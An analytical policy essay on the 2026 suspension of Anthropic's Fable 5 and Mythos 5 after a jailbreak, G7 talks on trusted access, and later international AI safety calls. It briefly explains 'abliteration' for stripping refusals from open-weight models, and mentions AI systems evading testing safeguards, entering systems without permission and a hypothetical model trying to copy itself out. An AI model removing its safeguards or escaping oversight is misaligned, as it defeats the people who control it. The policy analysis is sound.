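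Macron argued on commercial grounds that American AI companies would lose value if Washington could cut off foreign customers' access at any time. This is plausible for customers such as a bank or hospital that builds its systems around one model and would need months to replace it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig was already telling clients to prepare for controls on other frontier models, which costs money they might otherwise spend on AI.

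But customers who want a backup may choose another American model. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's models worked throughout the suspension. A French company that refused to depend on Washington at all would have had to use a less capable model, and its competitors might not have done the same. The argument is therefore stronger as a warning about repeated shutdowns than as a prediction about a single shutdown of less than three weeks.

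Macron's insurance against losing access was to put more money into French AI. His ministers and some members of parliament had similar ideas before the lunch. On 15 June Le Hénanff said that the suspension would help Europe reduce its technological dependence, according to RTL's *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West* (2026). In the National Assembly, Albertini, in *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*, told the government that tools used across Europe had stopped working overnight. He said the models were now reserved for Americans. The order required this, but in practice Americans had lost access too.

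Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels research institute, told the Associated Press that the episode showed how "extremely vulnerable" Europe, Canada and others could be. A European industry would eventually reduce that vulnerability but would take years to build, and access can be cut off in an evening. Until then, the threat to buy elsewhere may have little effect on Washington, since no European model is as good.

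Macron's insurance against losing access to American models is also in tension with his wish to keep frontier models from authoritarian regimes. A few days later, at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, he called for support for open source and a preference for European technology (Lellouche, 2026, *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source*). Open-weight models suit a country that fears being cut off because nobody can switch off a copy running on its own computers, but this also means nobody can take a copy back from a hostile government. The conflict is small while European open-weight models are well behind the frontier, but it would grow if Macron's investments succeeded.

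### The American case

Much of the case for the directive comes from Anthropic's own descriptions of its models. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic had said that no company could make such safeguards perfect and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Officials who believed these statements then heard that researchers had already bypassed the safeguards on a product with hundreds of millions of potential users, and they could not immediately be sure that the gap was small.

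Uljan Sharka, who runs the Italian company Domyn and attended the lunch, did not blame Trump. "They were pushed and forced to take action," he told Politico, referring to Anthropic's advertising of its models' skill at finding vulnerabilities. Sharka competes with Anthropic, but he has a point, because a company that says its product is too dangerous to release without safeguards should expect a government to take a failure of those safeguards seriously.

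Delay would also have carried a risk. The government could reverse a mistaken suspension, and the damage would mostly be lost work and annoyed customers. But if a hostile intelligence service used the model to find weaknesses in a power grid, no later order could take that knowledge away. It can be right to act on weak evidence when the action is reversible and the harm from waiting may not be, provided that someone checks the evidence quickly afterwards.

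The use of nationality is harder to defend. As written, the directive treated a German hospital's security team the same as a Chinese intelligence service, and did nothing about an American criminal. But the United States had no law designed for recalling an AI model, and export controls could take effect the same evening. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the administration publicly opposed anything like a licensing agency for AI, while its officials admitted in private that they could not leave the companies entirely alone. The directive looks like the result of that position, because officials had refused to design a process in advance and had to improvise one.

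Some of the people who wanted access back also thought the US government had been right to worry. Von der Leyen praised American efforts to make companies introduce powerful models responsibly, according to Payne and Brice, who covered the lunch for Reuters.

### The trusted partners scheme

Leaders at Évian discussed replacing a ban on all foreigners with a list of acceptable ones. Macron had already discussed the options with Amodei, and Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that he led the leaders' talks on using trusted partners to deploy the most advanced models. The partners would use the models to strengthen their defences against rivals such as China. Diplomats told The National that the talks were "delicate and evolving".

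The partners could have been countries or companies. If Washington trusted France as a whole, any French hospital or town council might qualify, and the French government would presumably have to vouch for them. If Washington approved companies one at a time, a large bank such as BNP Paribas might get access within weeks while a small hospital waited for years. Approving individual companies gives the United States more control, but approving countries is closer to what Macron wanted.

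Every new partner also adds a risk. Suppose that each organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting a hostile service use its account, through a stolen password or a dishonest employee, and that these chances are independent. With 100 partners, the chance of at least one such failure in a year is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

If each partner independently had a 1% chance of letting an intruder in, the chance of at least one breach among 200 partners would be 87%. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows why a security official might resist giving many partners access, even if all of them were friendly. The counterargument is that an intruder using a partner's account does not get a copy of the model. The company can monitor and close the account, so such a breach does less damage than theft of the model.

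Neither version would have ended the risk of a sudden cutoff, because Washington would have chosen the partners and could presumably have removed them. To give customers the certainty Macron said they needed, an agreement would have had to promise more, such as notice before a suspension or a chance to see the evidence for it. None of the reports from Évian mentions such a promise.

*G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (dpa, 2026) reports that the leaders explored common principles on access but did not agree on a joint declaration. In the following weeks, according to Axios, Altman proposed an American-led forum that would certify countries and companies and reward compliance with access to frontier models. His proposal would make access conditional on following common standards, whereas Macron presented access as something democracies already owed each other.

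### Von der Leyen's proposal

Von der Leyen put her case for sharing in terms of what Europe could offer in return. The United States had the most capable models, she said, while Europe had innovative companies and a large market for AI in industry. She proposed cooperation in three areas, according to the Greek news site To Manifesto:

- using AI in healthcare and industry, with the best laboratories on both sides working together
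- preparing for machines that will be better than people at almost everything, including protection against malicious developers
- testing new models, where Washington had put the commerce secretary in charge of voluntary checks and the EU had similar aims backed by law

She compared this to aviation, where the two sides test planes before anyone flies them and lead the world in safety. The comparison works well for testing, because if American and European officials trusted each other's results, a company would not have to repeat every test and both sides would learn of problems sooner.

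The comparison with aviation works less well for access. An aviation authority assesses whether a plane is likely to crash, which doesn't depend on who buys it. But a model that finds software vulnerabilities can pass every test of its safeguards and still be very dangerous when used by someone with permission to remove them. Officials therefore have to judge the customer as well as the product, and von der Leyen's proposal gives little detail on how they would do that together.

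Before the suspension, the EU had also been negotiating access to Mythos for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency. Hürriyet Daily News reported that EU officials, including some from ENISA, still expected to meet Anthropic in San Francisco on 18 June, the day after the lunch. Access for one public agency would be a much smaller concession than a scheme for whole countries, and ENISA could pass on warnings to many organisations that would never get the model.

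Merz said that the potential of the new technologies "should be available for all countries" and that Europe had to catch up. He probably did not mean "all countries" literally, since a trusted partners scheme is meant to exclude some.

### How access came back

Lutnick made the first concession in a letter dated 26 June, which allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Diplomats had used the same phrase at Évian, but here it meant more than 100 companies and federal agencies in the United States. The letter did not change access to Fable 5.

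The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to a small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Approved for more than 100 American organisations |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted |
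| 1 July | Available worldwide | Available to a set of American organisations; talks continue on other partners, including foreign ones |

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. However, the classifier also more often blocks harmless requests from programmers looking for bugs in their own code.

Anthropic also promised to give the US government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards before release. It promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide computing power for government research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common way to score jailbreaks. The proposed score depends on how much ability a jailbreak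 adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to discover.

A score of this kind could have helped in June. Anthropic thought the Amazon jailbreak added nothing to what other models could already do, while the government thought it was serious enough for a recall, and they had no agreed scale for judging it. The score would be more convincing if people outside the companies assigned it.

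Macron had predicted progress within weeks, and foreign customers regained access to Fable 5 almost immediately, but there is no good evidence that he caused this. Anthropic credits its new safeguards and its work with American officials, and Lutnick said the government had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Pressure from allies may have encouraged Washington to move faster, but the published terms contain no promise to any of them, and foreign customers' governments had no part in the arrangement.

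Macron had less success with Mythos 5, the model that cyber defenders most wanted. On 1 July, Anthropic was still discussing with the US government how to widen access for its Glasswing partners in the US and abroad.

The trusted partners scheme seems never to have got beyond discussion. No members, criteria or starting date became public, and the return of Fable 5 removed much of the urgency. Washington continued to decide case by case. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that the government's role in reviewing models before release was still unsettled. The limits on GPT-5.6 showed that the problem went beyond one company. The terms of 30 June would not prevent another directive.

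Britain has had some access through pre-release testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, helped look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards. An American company can therefore share a frontier model with a trusted foreign institution without a G7 scheme, although this kind of access does not help users such as French hospitals.

### How dangerous the models are

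Most of the public evidence on how dangerous the models are comes from Anthropic. Wingrove and Metz reported that when the company first shared Mythos in April, it warned that the model was too good at finding vulnerabilities to distribute widely. According to Hürriyet Daily News, Anthropic and its partners say Mythos can search large amounts of code on its own and find previously unknown flaws in software ranging from operating systems to web browsers. Anthropic has a commercial reason to advertise its model's skill, but it also withheld the model from most paying customers, which makes the warning somewhat more believable.

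The jailbreak that led to the directive doesn't show how much Mythos 5 could help an attacker. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed in June, Fable 5 found only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. To learn what Mythos 5 could do, officials would have to test such a model without its safeguards, and Anthropic's promise of early access should make that easier.

Macron and Washington agreed that it matters who can use these models, but what the models can do is also a reason to share them with allies. If American banks can use one to repair their systems and French banks cannot, attackers will have good reason to target France.

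### How long denial could last

Export controls can keep an American model from a hostile government, but that government can still use a Chinese one. According to Anthropic's tests, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could already do what the Amazon researchers had made Fable 5 do, so withholding Fable 5 would not have denied a hostile government that capability.

That case is a poor guide to the frontier as a whole because the task was easy enough that even Anthropic's less capable Haiku 4.5 could write the demonstration code. But China is the only major AI power besides the United States. Gomez had this in mind when he said at the lunch that the G7 should produce "the second most capable AI" as well as the most capable, WOKV reported. As long as China is second, a government that cannot get an American model may be able to get the next most capable one from China.

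Denying a hostile government access to an American model works only until an equally good model becomes available elsewhere. If an American company releases a model in October 2026 and an open-weight model matches it six months later, a hostile government could download the open-weight model in April 2027, the month of the French presidential election, and remove any built-in safeguards. If the lag were a year, it would have to wait until October 2027.

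Both lags are assumptions, and the real one could change with each generation of models. Training and running the best models takes many advanced chips, which the United States also restricts. Chinese developers may learn from American models, so losing access could slow them down. But a Chinese company may have better models than the ones it has published, and its government could ask to use them before their public release.

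Denying access is difficult in the meantime. Anthropic switched off its models for everyone in June because it could not reliably tell who was foreign. An officer of a hostile intelligence service who rents an account through a company in a friendly country is even harder to identify. Customer checks are still better than free access, because they will stop some of these people and leave others slower and closely watched.

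Denying access to each new generation of models can give democracies some time, though nobody can be sure in advance how much. The delay helps if defenders find and repair their most serious weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. It helps a European hospital much less if the hospital cannot use the model in the meantime, or has only the public version, whose safeguards may block requests for help finding flaws in its own software.

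## The planned platform of democracies

In June the US government acted alone in cutting off the newest American models and then restoring them. Macron wanted democracies to handle such matters together. Through the platform he announced on 17 June, they would set common standards for frontier models and share information about security. The announcement was the start of a negotiation, and Macron expected governments to take stock again after several months.

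### Standards and secrets

Common standards are useful because two competent laboratories can test the same model and get very different results. Suppose that each gives a model the same 100 hacking tasks, and that the model has a 10% chance of solving any of them on a single attempt. A laboratory that allows one attempt per task will report about 10 successes. If another allows ten independent attempts, the chance of solving each task at least once is

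1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

so it will report about 65. One government might think the model fairly harmless and the other might want to keep it off the market, though they had tested the same product. A standard would settle how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use and whether testers switch off its safeguards. Governments could then rely on one another's results.

Sharing security information is more delicate, because a warning about a flaw helps only while it stays secret. If French officials learnt that a model could break into a widely used banking program, they could warn other members so that their banks could repair the program before criminals heard of the flaw.

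These two tasks call for different memberships. A testing standard is public and becomes more useful as more countries adopt it, but an unrepaired flaw is harder to keep secret when more governments know about it. Macron gave both tasks to one platform and did not say which mattered more.

### What Macron left open

Macron never said which countries counted as democracies. He could have used an existing list, such as OECD membership, but that would have left out Brazil, India and Kenya, which he had just called fellow democracies. Inviting countries one by one would have avoided a written definition but offended those he did not invite.

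He also did not say who would run the platform. The G7 has no staff of its own, and the United States takes over its presidency from France in January. A platform that depended on the presidency would pass within months to a government that had shown little interest in it. A permanent secretariat would protect it from that, but would need funding and an agreed location.

Members of the platform might simply compare test results, or they might agree to keep a model off their markets until it passed a common test. The European Union's market alone is large enough for the threat of exclusion to worry an American company. Macron spoke of "discussion and cooperation", which suggests the milder option.

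### The bodies that already existed

Macron called the Global Partnership on AI an initial structure on which governments now had to build. Fourteen countries and the European Union founded it in 2020, and it merged with the OECD's work on AI in 2024. Its experts have mostly produced studies and practical projects on subjects such as responsible AI and the future of work. This work is useful to a ministry writing a policy, but the partnership was not designed to test frontier models or handle secrets. Its member governments also have very different views on regulation, which is easier to manage when the partnership only produces studies.

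The Hiroshima process involves companies more directly. Developers of advanced AI voluntarily report how they follow its code of conduct, and the OECD publishes their answers. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that 19 organisations answered the first round in April 2025 and 31 had answered the revised version by October 2026. Seven were Japanese both times, so all of the net growth came from outside Japan. Sixty-nine countries and the European Union have joined a "Friends Group" that supports the process.

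That is a respectable following for a voluntary scheme, and it already extends well beyond the G7. But companies describe their own conduct in the reports, and nobody tests their models to check what they write. The reports are also public, which makes them unsuitable for telling a government about a dangerous flaw.

The G7 leaders' texts at Évian did not mention the Hiroshima process, as Tanner and colleagues pointed out, although the digital ministers had praised its revised reporting framework less than three weeks earlier. The leaders may have left it out simply because they adopted no declaration on AI. Macron did not mention it in his statement either, and named only the body that France had helped to create.

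A third group already did much of what Macron described. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, governments agreed to link the public institutes that test advanced AI. The UK government announced that the institutes would share information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks, monitor incidents, and make their technical work compatible. The founding members included the United States, France, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya, but not China. The group now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

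Macron did not explain why democracies needed a new platform when they had this network. The best explanation is probably that its members are technical institutes. They can agree on how to measure a model's skill at hacking, but unlike ministers and leaders, they cannot decide whether a French hospital may use the model or order a bank to repair its systems. If the platform was meant to fill that gap, it needed political authority more than another set of experts, but Macron did not specify what authority it would have.

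### Altman's forum

The forum Altman proposed at the lunch would set testing standards, as Macron's platform would, and give nations a place to cooperate. It would also add valuable impartial expert analysis of what models can do. In June, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious a single jailbreak was, and no outside body had the standing to say who was right. Even a perfect common test would not have settled the disagreement, because someone would still have had to judge how dangerous the result was.

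The idea had been circulating for some time. Gizmodo reported that shortly before the summit, OpenAI had joined Anthropic in calling for an international AI watchdog. Anthropic was concerned that models were becoming able to train more advanced successors, which could speed up progress and make it harder for people to stay in control. A forum focused on this risk needs to follow research inside the companies, while one focused on cyberattacks can start with the finished model.

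Altman and Macron also differed about who should be in charge. After the summit, Altman promoted a version led by the United States, in which countries that met the standards would earn access to frontier models. Amodei also called for American leadership at Évian, and Capacity observed that he did so five days after the American government had forced his models offline. An American-led forum would have been an awkward success for Macron, who wanted to make France less dependent on Washington, but it would have offered members access to models they badly wanted. Macron's platform had no comparable reward.

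Both companies have a commercial interest in uniform rules. This is a reason not to let them write the standards alone, but it hardly justifies rejecting common testing.

### The Call for Control and the Security Council

On 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal they had written together. It was the most specific call for international rules that month. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined by the launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026).

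The full text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is less than a page long. The signatories begin with recent incidents in which AI systems got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real-world systems without permission. They then make three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
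- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing bodies and "explore creating" an international institution to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described the appeal as a demand for binding safety measures. The leaders used the word "mandatory" in their request to companies, but only the signatories' parliaments or the European Union could make the tests compulsory, and the leaders did not promise to ask them to do so.

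Even so, the Call answers several questions that Macron had left open. Any UN member could join the institution, which would check compliance as well as set standards. The thresholds are a particularly good idea because governments could agree in advance on what would prompt them to negotiate, such as a model that can break into a well-defended network unaided. They would then have less to argue about when such a model appeared. The leaders did not specify any thresholds, and choosing them would be difficult.

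France did not sign at the launch. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) also listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed. Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries on the Finnish list, which also included von der Leyen for the European Commission. Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates signed, so the signatories were not limited to democracies.

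France's absence is odd, because the Call asked for international regulation, as Macron himself had three months earlier. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France's minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, had not commented by 23 September, and cautioned that not signing is different from opposing. Macron may have wanted to save the subject for an initiative of his own. The new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, did have one in mind, since he had said that week that he hoped to broker a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency.

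On 23 September the UN Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI and international security. Amodei told the council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) sets out the speakers' proposals, which were more practical than the headlines suggested.

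Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Without a common definition, one country might count every blocked hacking attempt and another only successful attacks, and nobody could tell where the problem was getting worse. Altman asked for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn one another of new vulnerabilities. This closely resembled the security half of Macron's platform, but Altman was now proposing it to a body on which China and Russia have permanent seats.

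Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open AI models. After an autonomous AI agent took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face in July, he suggested that companies should have to share the full record of what their agents did, so that defenders elsewhere could learn from it. He also warned against concentrating powerful AI in a few companies and countries, which is an argument against any closed group, including a group of democracies.

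Xinhua reports no resolution or other decision from the meeting.

### A club or a universal forum

The case for a club is that members who already trust each other with intelligence can also share information about software flaws, and that a small group can agree quickly. Suppose each government has a 98% chance of accepting a proposed text and decides independently. All seven G7 countries would then accept it 87% of the time, but all 193 UN members would do so only 2% of the time. The real odds are better because governments bargain and follow their allies. The General Assembly can also adopt a text by majority, but that does not make an unwilling country test its models.

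A club would also include most of the relevant computing power, as long as the United States joined. According to the UN panel's first report, as summarised by Tanner and colleagues, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. A club without either country could therefore have at most about 10%. China's absence is a serious gap, but a far smaller one than the absence of the United States would be.

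The objection to a club is that AI built outside it can still harm its members. A criminal can use a Chinese open-weight model to attack a hospital in Lyon, whatever tests the democracies require of their own companies. If people lost control of an AI system, it would matter little which country had built it. China might also treat the club's standards as an attempt to hold it back and put more effort into building its own institutions.

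At a conference in Shanghai in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China first proposed in 2025. Chinese officials present the organization as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation. Many governments mainly want computing power, training and affordable models, so the offer appeals to them. A group of rich democracies that offered them only safety rules would have trouble competing.

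The UN offers a more neutral place to talk. All 193 member states were entitled to a seat at its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put building up countries' capacity first, while most others put safety first. In a later expert discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, some participants saw the dialogue as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI rules, while others found it abstract. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

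| Forum | Who would take part | Main purpose | Position at the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macron's platform | Several democracies | Common standards and shared security information | No published members or rules |
| Altman's forum | Nations that accept common standards, with the United States leading in the later version | Testing standards and impartial analysis | A proposal |
| Institution in the Call for Control | UN members | Standards, verification and meetings when models cross thresholds | Signatories ask UN members to explore it |
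| World AI Cooperation Organization | Countries that join China's initiative | Cooperation on innovation | 29 countries have signed the founding agreement |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Discussion of AI governance | One session held, one to come |

Amodei's proposals to the Security Council suggest how governments could divide the work among different forums. He wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways to verify compliance. China has its own reasons to agree, because an engineered disease could spread there as easily as to France. He also wanted common tests and notice of incidents that threaten global security.

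Democracies could keep unrepaired software flaws to themselves and still negotiate with China on weapons and incident reports. This seems better than either a club or a universal forum alone. Verification would be hard, and harder than counting missiles, because a government can train or run a model in an ordinary-looking data centre and would not want foreigners examining its most valuable software. An agreement without verification might still be useful if each side had little to gain from cheating. That condition is more plausible for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, which governments already carry out against one another.

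### The American objection

On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He wanted to encourage AI and "not rein it in", according to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He added that his government would watch it closely and try to keep its lead safely and responsibly.

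American policy had been moving in this direction for months. An executive order Trump signed on 2 June asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release, and expressly ruled out a licensing system. At the Geneva dialogue in July, the American speaker, White House science adviser Katie Strickland, emphasised AI adoption, economic growth and uses that preserve liberty.

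The objection has a reasonable argument behind it. International rules would fall mainly on American companies, because most of the computing power is American, while most of the governments voting on the rules would be little affected. A rival could also sign the rules and quietly break them. If the United States slowed down and China did not, the democracies might be less safe than with no agreement.

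But the June directive showed that the same government would restrict a frontier model within hours when it saw a danger. It therefore objected less to restricting AI than to sharing the decision with others. Washington is also willing to form international groups when it leads them. At a State Department summit in June, it signed a joint statement on a pro-growth approach to AI with 34 other nations. A platform of democracies might have appealed to Washington as a coalition against China, but probably not as a regulator, and Macron had described it as partly both.

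In the same debate, Macron said that every region should develop its own computing power and language models, and that governments must be able to audit the systems they use instead of depending on "a handful of private actors". He acknowledged a global race to build frontier models and said France intended to take part. He also asked for more cooperation on the use of AI in space, defence and cybersecurity. China Daily's account of the speech does not mention the platform of democracies.

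### What the ministers did

On 22 September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken that day with his G7 counterparts about setting up an international organisation for AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). There appears to be no public record of who took part or what they decided, so it is unclear whether this was the ministerial meeting Macron had announced, or whether it finalised anything. There also appears to be no public record of the leaders' gathering he had promised.

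The first well-documented meeting came on 20 October, when Le Hénanff hosted the G7's digital ministers online. 春夏冬 describes it as a follow-up to the ministers' meeting in May and the Évian summit, and does not mention a meeting in September. All seven countries, the European Union and the OECD took part in the discussion of AI security. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined only for the discussion of children online, so the G7 members were the only countries to discuss frontier models, a smaller group than the "number of democracies" Macron had spoken of.

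France issued a chair's statement afterwards, which records a discussion but does not commit the members as a joint declaration would. It covers the misuse of frontier models for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and radiological weapons, as well as unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The ministers discussed precautions that developers could take at every stage, including before release. They also saw a need for a common G7 approach to identifying risks and sharing information about incidents.

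For the practical work, the ministers pointed to existing bodies, including the network of testing institutes, the OECD, the Hiroshima process and international standards organisations such as ISO. This was sensible, since a new institution would have needed years to build the same expertise. It was also a small victory for Japan, because the Hiroshima process was back in a G7 text four months after the leaders had left it out.

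The G7 had a more immediate coordination problem. It already discussed AI security in four separate groups, for digital policy, cybersecurity agencies, financial cyber experts and foreign ministries. A serious incident at a bank could involve all four, and each might wait for another to act. The ministers therefore considered a high-level group to connect them, especially in an emergency, but left it as an option and did not create it.

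France did propose a new international platform that day, but it was for scientific cooperation on the risks children face online, and even that needed further talks before it could start.

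## The Paris Call of November 2026

The G7's digital ministers left the practical work on frontier models to existing bodies when they met on 20 October. Macron tried again on 9 November with a larger group that included AI companies, and this time he got a signed text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It is about a thousand words long, and its commitments are voluntary, so a signatory that ignores them breaks no law.

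### The meeting at the Élysée

About fifty people took part, some at the presidential palace and others by video. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) had reported three days earlier that Macron was inviting researchers and people from industry. Eight countries besides France had a representative, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), from the Spanish news agency EFE. Business AM's *La France souhaite mieux maîtriser les risques liés à l'IA* (2026) lists them as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

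US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and officials from the OECD and the United Nations also took part. Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined by video. The official list of participants included nobody from the European Union, which Business AM found notable given how much the EU does to regulate AI.

The Paris Call mentions Évian once. Its preamble lists "the G7 Evian AI meeting" among the efforts that had laid the groundwork, along with the Hiroshima process, the safety commitments companies made at Seoul in 2024, the Security Council meeting in September and the Call for Control. The Paris Call does not credit Évian with an agreement or mention the platform of democracies that Macron had announced there.

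### The promises and their wording

The Call's three main commitments contain about a dozen separate promises. Some bind all signatories, while others bind only governments or only the companies that develop frontier models. The wording below is from the full text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

| Subject | Who promises | Wording |
|---|---|---|
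| A common framework for testing models and managing their risks | Policymakers, researchers and developers | "are committed to establishing" |
| Publishing test results that are not sensitive | Everyone | "agree to publish" |
| Meeting the safety standards of national authorities | Everyone | "commit to ensure strict compliance" |
| Legal responsibility for large-scale damage | Policymakers | "recognize the need" to clarify it |
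| Telling others about capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" |
| Evaluation by independent outsiders | Developers | Commit to support it "where appropriate" |
| Ways of shutting models down | Developers | "commit to implement" |
| Removal of a model's safeguards | Developers | "acknowledge the risk" |
| Internal governance | Developers | "committed to working on" a clear structure |
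| Sharing information about serious incidents | Everyone | "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements |
| A new mechanism for cooperating on incidents | Everyone | Recognise the value of "exploring whether" it would help |
| Channels for whistleblowers | Policymakers | "commit to offer" |

None of these promises has a deadline, a numerical threshold or a penalty.

### Common tests

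The first commitment comes closest to what Macron wanted in June. Policymakers, researchers and developers promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and methods that keep up with the models' abilities. The framework is meant to focus on misuse, particularly for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that people could lose control of because they act more independently or pursue aims their developers did not intend.

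This goes further than Évian, where the leaders only asked their finance ministers to keep discussing AI. But the signatories did not decide who would write the framework. They said the international network of testing institutes could make results easier to compare, but did not assign it the work. They also set no deadline.

The promise to publish is more concrete. Signatories agree to release their evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. If each entry also recorded the test conditions, outsiders could properly compare results from different laboratories.

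The limit to "non-sensitive" findings could undo much of this. Suppose a company runs ten tests on a new model. Eight find nothing alarming, but two show that the model can break into hospital networks. The company would be right to withhold the details of those two, which would help attackers. But if it published only the other eight, a reader of the repository would conclude that the model was safe. The signatories could solve this by listing every test and giving a severity rating for those whose details they withhold, but they have not promised to do so.

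### Accountability and shutdown

The text's strongest wording is the promise to ensure "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards". "Competent national authorities" set or recognise these standards, so the strength of the promise depends on the country. Companies in France already have to comply with the AI Act, so the promise adds little there. The United States has no comparable federal law, so companies there have few such standards to meet.

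The phrase is also unclear for companies that operate worldwide. If Japan recognised a demanding test for frontier models, OpenAI might have to pass it only before selling a model in Japan, or it might have promised to pass it for every model it makes. The second reading would let any strict signatory set requirements that apply worldwide, which the companies surely did not intend. "National" also fits Europe poorly, since the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models there, is part of the European Commission.

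Governments promised less on liability. They only recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. Current law leaves a gap here. If an AI agent run by an American company from a data centre in Ireland shut down a Norwegian port, the port's lawyers would first have to find out which country's courts could hear the case. The signatories want clearer rules both to help the people harmed and to give AI companies "legal certainty".

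Developers made two promises about openness. They will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, though the text leaves open whether they must tell the public or only a government. They will also support evaluation by qualified outsiders, provided it is appropriate, proportionate to the risk, and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". Under that last condition, a company that already lets a public institute test its models can continue as before, but a company that allows no outside testing could argue that this is its existing practice.

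The promise to build "fail-safe mechanisms" for shutting models down drew the most attention. Companies can already shut down products that run on their own computers, as Anthropic did after the June directive, but the promise also covers training and internal use, which is new. A company may use its newest model internally for months before releasing it, when outsiders have little chance of noticing that something has gone wrong.

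A shutdown mechanism is useful only if someone decides to use it in time, and the signatories did not agree on what should trigger a shutdown. They also count "restrictions" and "pauses" as fail-safes, so a company could meet the promise by limiting a model's access to the internet. The promise covers only operations within the developer's control, which excludes every downloaded copy of an open-weight model. Signatories such as Mistral and Black Forest Labs publish open-weight models.

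Developers acknowledge a danger from open-weight models but do not promise to act on it. The text mentions "abliteration", a technique for making a model stop refusing requests. Someone with a copy of the model compares its internal activity when it refuses and when it complies, finds the pattern that goes with refusing, and edits the parameters to suppress it. This costs little compared with training a model. Developers note that they should address this risk while keeping the benefits of open models for research and safety, and a text signed by both Anthropic and Hugging Face was unlikely to go further.

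### Warnings and whistleblowers

Macron summed up the meeting in a post on X, which Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reported in English. He wrote that he had obtained commitments from everyone on three priorities, including better sharing of alerts after a serious incident. The signed text is weaker. Its third commitment opens with a general promise of information sharing and early warning, but in the details the signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening their existing reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what its scope might be. A government could fulfil that last part by considering a mechanism and deciding against it.

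The list of what to report is better. It includes serious cyber incidents, incidents in which people lose control of an AI system, and early signs of serious harm. Early signs matter because a failed attempt may be the only warning before one that succeeds. If a model in a test tries to copy itself to an outside server and a firewall stops it, a company that reports only damage would have nothing to report, even though other laboratories would want to know. The signatories also want AI companies to share information directly with each other as well as through governments, which should save time in an emergency.

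But they did not define "serious". Bengio had asked the Security Council in September for a common definition of an AI incident, and the Call leaves that definition for later.

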